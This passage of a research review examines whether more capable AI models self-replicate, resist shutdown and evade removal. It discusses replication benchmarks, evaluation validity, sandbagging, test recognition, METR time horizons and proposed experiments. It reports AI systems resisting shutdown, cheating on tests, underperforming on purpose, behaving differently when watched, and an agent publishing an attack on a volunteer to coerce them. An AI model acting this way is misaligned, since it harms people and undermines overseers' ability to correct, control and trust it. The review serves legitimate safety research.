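Lindsey, who works on the same company's interpretability team, wrote seven months later that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most obvious kind of training generalised poorly. Their success shows that good generalisation is possible, but Lindsey's judgement suggests that developers cannot yet count on it.

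Results from other experiments are mixed:

- Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, substantially reduced this kind of misbehaviour by training models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training.
- OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of a similar method tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, a model trained on documents about aligned AI did about as well as one trained on documents about misaligned AI.
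- Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods for ten known failures, such as deception. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and beat those of 28 experienced researchers.

The later training may explain why Anthropic's improvements lasted and OpenAI's did not. After training on their documents, Kutasov and colleagues used harmlessness training, which would reinforce the same lessons, while OpenAI used reasoning training, which was not meant to. OpenAI's result is more worrying for future models because developers use a lot of reasoning training to make models more capable.

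Chen and colleagues' result supports the argument that defenders will improve along with the models, because AI can speed up the search for better training methods. But their agents worked on failures that public tests already measure. A developer cannot use that method directly on a tendency that no test has revealed.

The problem persists in newer models. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from six developers, including its own, and still found misaligned behaviour when it looked for it. It also pointed to a real case in which a volunteer rejected an OpenClaw agent's contribution to a software project, and the agent published an attack on the volunteer to force them to change their mind.

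Thorstad argues that technical methods for making agents accept shutdown can greatly reduce how well a model does its job. A developer competing for customers would then have a reason not to use them, even if they worked.

The evidence does not establish that more capable models are generally more or less inclined to resist shutdown or replicate. This inclination has both risen and fallen from one model to another, and the differences depend heavily on training and instructions. Models' growing skill at replication is therefore not enough to predict that they will attempt it more often without some further reason to expect that training will fail.

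### When a person releases the agent

Whether a model is inclined to replicate matters much less if someone wants it to. Suppose that a million people download an open-weight model and one in 200,000 tries to get it to replicate. That makes five attempts, even if the model would never have tried on its own. The developer can make those attempts harder by training the model to refuse, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals with further training.

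A person can also supply things that agents struggle to get. Every model failed RepliBench's identity check, but a human accomplice can pass such a check and open the account for the agent. Someone who deliberately releases an agent can pay for its first servers, improve its harness when the agent fails, and restart it after a takedown. With that help, the agent doesn't need a motive to survive or all the skills in METR's scenario.

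Refusals are more effective when a company controls the model, because users cannot retrain it and the company can close their accounts. But developers differ in how well they train models to refuse. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme harmful positions, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any such request. The study did not test replication, but it shows that a newer, more capable model can still readily help with something harmful.

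The risk from deliberate release depends on the model least likely to refuse, among those capable enough, because someone looking for a model to release will choose one that cooperates. If nine developers train their models to refuse and a tenth does not, the average propensity is low, but anyone who wants the tenth model can get it.

An agent's inclination to resist shutdown matters again once it is running, because the person who released it may change their mind, or the police may make them try to stop it. An agent that obeys a command to stop would be easier to remove than one that treats the command as an obstacle to its task, provided the command still reaches every copy.

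## What evidence would distinguish the views

Most of the evidence on replication and resistance to shutdown comes from staged tests, and people draw opposite conclusions from the same tests. In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published a review of how much such tests can prove. They rated 19 existing studies for what they show about eight properties that might contribute to loss of control: agency, autonomous replication, persuasion, self-preservation, strategic deception, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances), reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fitted the training but not the designers' intentions).

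### How much the existing studies can prove

Three of the authors independently rated each study on construct validity (whether a test measures the property it claims to measure), content validity (whether it covers all the important parts of that property) and external validity (how well the results would hold in real conditions). They rated each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote.

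Fixed rules determined each study's label from its ratings. A study with any "insufficient" rating counted as speculative evidence. A study with at least two "reasonable" ratings and no "insufficient" ones counted as showing that the property was highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on its findings. Any other study counted as weak evidence for or against the property.

Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that some evidence supports it but has significant flaws. The label describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. They also checked how stricter or more generous raters might have changed the results, and the table shows these changes for five of the properties.

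| Property | Strict scoring | Actual scoring | Generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |

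Replication was rated "speculative" because the only two included studies that covered it, RepliBench and the 32-system study by Pan and colleagues, pointed in opposite directions, and the rules rate a tie as "speculative". The studies weren't poor. Both were rated "reasonable" for construct validity and "caution" on the other criteria. One more study could break the tie. Palisade's experiment, which came out after study collection ended in August 2025, would probably count as weak evidence that models can replicate.

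The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it is now well out of date, probably most of all in its judgement on situational awareness. That judgement relied heavily on a study in which the models of the time failed tests of this ability, whereas some later Claude models often produced text saying that they might be in a test.

The ratings are also fairly subjective. The three raters agreed unanimously on 60% of 75 scores, and two of the three agreed on almost all the others. But about 79% of individual ratings were "caution", so much of that agreement could be chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, one standard measure came to only 0.24, though another that handles lopsided ratings better came to 0.67. All three raters are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has long warned about these risks. Their affiliation would matter more if the conclusions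 were stronger, but no property was rated above "weakly plausible", even though the studies were chosen partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive findings.

Uuk and colleagues doubt that anyone could responsibly test the most dangerous properties in a way that gives results that reliably apply outside the lab. The most realistic test of whether people could remove a replicating agent would be to release one on the internet and try to remove it, which no responsible researcher would do. Palisade's chain of copies across four countries came fairly close to such a test, but the researchers had rented every machine and stopped after three copies. Realistic demonstrations would therefore be missing whether or not models could persist in the real world, so their absence is not evidence for either side.

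The review rates whether a property is present, but it does not assess whether the property grows with capability or outpaces the defences against it. For the dispute about persistence, that omission is more basic than any lack of realism. Even 19 flawless studies that only showed the property was present would not settle the moving-defence claim.

### Errors that make models look weaker

A test may fail to show all that a model can do. Researchers try to prevent this through elicitation, which includes choosing a harness, wording the instructions and allowing enough time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a careful version. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness that suits it, and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs each main task six times and checks whether the model had a large enough text allowance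 to finish.

Elicitation especially complicates comparisons over time. A newer model may look worse than it is if researchers test it with a harness they built for an older one. But if they build the best harness they can for each model, some of the improvement may come from better harnesses. Testing each new model with both the old harness and a new one would show how much of a rise in replication scores comes from the model.

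Models might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR looked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped establish that it was probably not sandbagging. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the measurements weren't misleading. Like the monitoring inside AI companies, the review depends on models writing out their reasoning.

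To sandbag, a model has to understand what a test is for and fail convincingly, so the resulting error may grow with capability. Suppose an older model tries its best and succeeds in 40% of runs, while a newer one could succeed in 80% but deliberately fails half of those. Both would score 40%, although the newer model's real success rate is twice as high. The steep rise in replication scores up to 2026 suggests that sandbagging has not hidden much so far, but if scores stopped rising, possible sandbagging would be a reason for caution before concluding that capability had stopped rising too.

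### When a model recognises the test

Recognising a test can push results in either direction. If a model recognises a test in a share a of runs, the rate of bad behaviour that researchers measure is

measured rate = a × r_test + (1 − a) × r_real

where r_test is how often it misbehaves when it knows it is in a test and r_real is how often it does so when it believes the situation is real.

Suppose two models both misbehave 10% of the time when they think the situation is real and 1% of the time when they recognise a test. The older model recognises 20% of tests and misbehaves in 8.2% of all tests. The newer one recognises 80% and misbehaves in 2.8%. The newer model is no safer outside the laboratory, even though its measured rate of misbehaviour is about two-thirds lower.

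If the two rates were swapped, the newer model would seem to have become worse. That might happen if a model treated a test as a game without consequences. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the shutdown experiments is a mild example.

More capable models are probably better at recognising tests, so this error affects the measured relationship between capability and propensity. A study of that relationship therefore needs an estimate of *a* for each model. Asking a model afterwards whether it noticed the test is a poor way to estimate *a*. Uuk and colleagues recommend testing what models do rather than relying on their self-reports, partly because a correct answer may only show that the model has seen the test before.

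### Errors that make models look stronger

Easy targets raise every model's success rate and can hide differences between models, as the break-in step did in Palisade's test. The later steps also leave little room to measure further progress, because Claude Opus 4.6 already has an overall success rate of 81%.

Cheating can also raise scores, and METR found many cases of it when reviewing GPT-5's reasoning. In its time-horizon tests, METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to flag suspicious runs, which several people check before changing any scores. Replication tests need similar checks, because a reply from the target machine doesn't by itself prove that a complete copy is running there.

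The tasks are usually tidier than real work. METR's are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Keeping a copy unnoticed for six months is a messier task than getting it to answer a request, because no program can show the agent whether it is succeeding.

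### Tests that the best models have outgrown

A test stops being useful for comparison once the best models pass nearly all of it. METR's measure of general capability ran into this problem in 2026. The measure is called the 50% time horizon, and it is the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, at which a model has an even chance of success. METR fits a curve of roughly this form to each model's results:

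P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer.

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes the width of that range to the set of tasks being nearly saturated. The model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. METR (2026) had already acknowledged that it timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In May, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

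Longer tasks are expensive to produce. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, and the tasks might be too easy for a new model within a year.

METR released a harder set of tasks in November. Using that set, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a time horizon of 12 hours in February would have grown to nearly 70 hours by November. The measured 27 hours doesn't show that progress slowed, because the new tasks are harder and the February estimate was very uncertain. The gap shows the risk of combining results from two different tests into one trend line.

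METR's trend is more reliable than its individual figures. In a reanalysis published at the end of November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but one kind of systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. That range includes the 40 hours that the LessWrong discussion mentioned earlier set as the minimum for rogue replication, so METR's figures cannot show whether public models have reached it.

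Equal jumps in time horizon don't reflect equal jumps in skill. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Anyone plotting replication or shutdown resistance against time horizon could mistake the effect of this flat stretch in difficulty for a change in the models.

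#### What a time horizon says about persistence

A 27-hour time horizon means that an agent has an even chance of completing tasks that take people 27 hours. Agents usually finish such work several times faster than people do, so the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can run by itself. An agent that must avoid serious mistakes also needs much better than even odds. If k were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks.

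How much this limits a rogue agent depends on whether staying in operation is one long task or many short ones. Cotra suggests that longer projects are easier to divide up, so agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size, but doubts that this would fully work because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole. Renewing a server each week is a short task that an agent can repeat, but to answer an investigator's questions consistently after weeks of leaving records, the agent has to take into account everything it has done before.

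The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. The Newsroom America article *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, but a time horizon based on checkable tasks probably overstates how well agents can hide from an intelligent opponent.

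### Designs that would separate the views

The table lists five kinds of study and the results each side would expect. Proponents think more capable models will be harder to remove even as defences improve, while sceptics think hardware, money and defenders set the limit on how hard removal becomes.

| Design | Proponents expect | Sceptics expect |
|---|---|---|
| Successive models against a fixed defence | Newer models replicate more often and last longer | Newer models replicate more often but may not last longer |
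| One model against graded defences | Success falls gradually as defences improve | Success falls to almost nothing once basic security is in place |
| Attackers and defenders given equal models | Copies last longer with each generation | Copies last no longer, or less long |
| Lifetimes of real unauthorised deployments | More capable agents last longer under similar monitoring | Lifetimes depend on how closely anyone was watching |
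| Propensity across capability levels | More capable models resist more often, whoever trained them | Differences follow training, with no general trend |

Palisade's experiment used the first design, and both sides could have predicted its main finding. A more useful version would leave the copies running and have a fixed team of defenders hunt for them, because the two sides disagree about how long copies would last.

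#### One model against graded defences

In the second design, researchers would start with an undefended target and add protections one at a time. If a model's success rate falls slowly, from 80% to 65%, 50% and 40%, the model is finding ways round the defences. If the rate falls from 80% to 5% and then to zero, ordinary security is enough. Defenders would also learn which protection to install first from the step at which the rate collapses.

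Testing several models on the same series of increasingly difficult targets would help with saturation, because a newer model that matches an older one on the easy targets might still succeed on harder ones where the older one fails. Researchers would need many targets at each level of difficulty as well as many runs. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If defended networks are similar, a hundred runs against one network would mainly show which of these three groups it belonged to.

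#### Attackers and defenders with equal models

The third design tests the moving-defence claim most directly. The next table gives invented figures for the average number of days before defenders remove a copy, for three generations of models.

| | Defenders use generation 1 | Defenders use generation 2 | Defenders use generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses generation 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Agent uses generation 2 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
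| Agent uses generation 3 | 30 | 19 | 12 |

The agents' lifetimes triple from 10 days to 30 against first-generation defenders, so the fixed-defence claim is clearly true in this example. When both sides improve together, lifetimes rise from 10 days to 11 and then 12, so the moving-defence claim is barely true, and slightly better defenders would make it false. An experiment that kept the defenders at generation 1 would have measured only the larger increase.

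With the invented figures, if defenders are always one generation behind, they use first-generation tools against second-generation agents, and copies last 18 days instead of 11. This delay extends the copies' survival more than two generations of progress on both sides does. Organisations are often slow to adopt new tools, so researchers should test this case as well as the one where both sides are at the same generation.

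Such experiments would need many runs. If each copy faces a constant risk of removal, about 33 runs in each condition would usually be enough to detect a doubling in lifetime, but detecting a rise from 10 days to 12 would take about 470 per condition. The contest could still be unfair if both sides had equal models, because real defenders can read their own logs, change passwords and call the police, while an agent can choose which organisation to attack.

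#### Measuring real lifetimes

Records of real unauthorised deployments are more realistic evidence than staged tests. For each case, investigators would need to know which model was involved, what monitoring was in place, and when the deployment started, was detected and was removed. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents supply some of this information, but there are far too few cases to compare models under similar monitoring.

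Nobody knows how many cases go undetected, but a company could estimate the number by planting harmless practice deployments on its own systems. Suppose it plants 20 and its staff find 12 within a month, a detection rate of 60%. If they also find six real deployments that month, there were probably about ten in total. This estimate would be too low if the real ones were better hidden, so the company would need practice deployments that vary in how hard they are to find.

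Uuk and colleagues support incident reporting but call it insufficient for the most dangerous cases, which people might be unable to detect, trace to a model or recover from. Lifetime records are therefore most useful for showing whether small deployments are becoming harder to remove. They are less suited to large deployments, since the first clear evidence might come from a disaster.

#### Separating capability from training

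To find out whether capability itself changes propensity, researchers would need models that differ in capability but had the same training in how to behave. A single developer could provide them by applying that training to small, medium and large versions of a model. Comparing models from different companies cannot separate the effect of capability from the effect of training, which was one of the difficulties in AISI's 23-model study.

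If resistance to shutdown rose with size in a family of models trained the same way, and did so again with a different style of training, instrumental convergence would be a good explanation. If resistance rose with size under one style of training but fell under another, capability would be a poor guide to what models will try. Developers could run these experiments now, but outsiders mostly can't, because companies rarely release their models at intermediate stages of training.

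### How much one result should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives a simple way to compare these designs. It says how far a new result should move someone's belief in a claim:

odds after = odds before × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if it is false)

Suppose someone thinks the moving-defence claim has a 50% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 1. A new model then copies itself onto an undefended machine. They think this had a 95% chance of happening if the claim is true and an 85% chance if it is false, because the test has no defenders and ordinary progress would be enough to pass it. The result multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, which raises the probability from 50% to only about 53%. A result three times as likely if the claim is true would raise it to 75%.

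| Result | Chance if claim is true | Chance if claim is false | Ratio | Belief moves from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on an undefended machine | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 53% |
| Failure on the same machine | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 25% |
| Longer lifetime against equally improved defenders | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| The same, with a 50% chance that the test says nothing about real conditions | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |

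The probabilities are illustrative, and people on different sides would choose different ones. But the table shows why a startling demonstration can leave the disagreement almost unchanged. If both sides expected the demonstration to succeed, they would have learned much only from a failure.

About ten independent successes on undefended machines would provide as much evidence as one result with a likelihood ratio of 3. Ten successes against targets with the same kind of planted weakness would provide closer to the evidence of one success, because they are not independent. The same results are much stronger evidence on other questions. For example, the jump from 6% to 81% in Palisade's test should remove most doubt that newer models are better at making copies.

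The last row shows how poor external validity weakens the evidence. If there is a 50% chance that the test has no bearing on real conditions, and in that case the same result is 60% likely whichever claim is true, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. Making a test more realistic can therefore strengthen the evidence as much as making its result more dramatic.

People with different starting beliefs will still disagree after seeing the same good evidence. Suppose a result is three times as likely if more capable models are harder to shut down and contain than if they aren't. Someone who gave that view a 10% chance would move to 25%, and someone who gave it 90% would move to 96%. They would need several such results to come close to agreeing. It would help if both sides wrote down before an experiment how likely they thought each result was, since it is easy to say afterwards that a result was no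 surprise.

### Who still tests for replication

Replication once featured prominently in companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company will test for and how it will respond. METR's 2024 post on rogue replication (copied on Longterm Wiki) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all included replication tests in their frameworks. It added that 27 nations at that year's AI Seoul Summit had agreed on thresholds for severe risks and had named autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as one of the abilities concerned.

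METR decided in 2024 not to prioritise a replication threshold. Its researchers disagreed about whether minimally capable rogue agents were likely to reach a dangerous scale, which they put at more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips or the equivalent. In the earlier example, renting that many chips would cost nearly $200 million a year.

The companies moved in a similar direction. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the replication threshold in its framework with one for automating AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in the framework's July 2026 version that applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI is a plausible cause. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked model autonomy, which included replication. In April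 2025, the company moved replication to its research categories, which were for risks that did not yet meet all its criteria for tracking. Those criteria included being plausible, measurable and severe.

There are good arguments for these changes. A model that could automate AI research would probably have most of the technical skills that replication requires, and it could do more harm inside a company with thousands of chips than on a few rented servers. It is also hard to set a replication threshold for a model, because whether a copy can survive depends on prices, unsecured machines and defenders. A model could reach the threshold without changing.

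Critics can reply that a threshold for research progress covers the wrong models. It applies to a company's most advanced systems, but the replicator that is hardest to shut down may be a small open-weight model that could never automate research. The LessWrong essay *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation* had already argued that the field was neglecting the danger. Downgrading a risk because it is hard to measure also reduces the pressure to measure it better.

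I think the second objection is stronger than the companies' defenders allow.

A company has to say in advance what it will do about a bad result if it tracks a risk, but not if it only researches the risk.

Testing has continued without the thresholds. AISI built RepliBench and published a trend in its scores, Palisade ran its experiment in May 2026, and Anthropic's own Frontier Red Team published its study of cheap devices in October. Shanghai AI Laboratory and several academic groups have also run replication tests. But these groups use different targets, harnesses and definitions of success, which makes it hard to track one measurement across generations of models.

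Regulators may provide more continuity. Uuk and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that companies must assess. The mandate of South Korea's AI safety institute also covers loss of control, while the American equivalent focuses on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. None of these bodies appears to have published a test that gives both agents and defenders better models over several generations.
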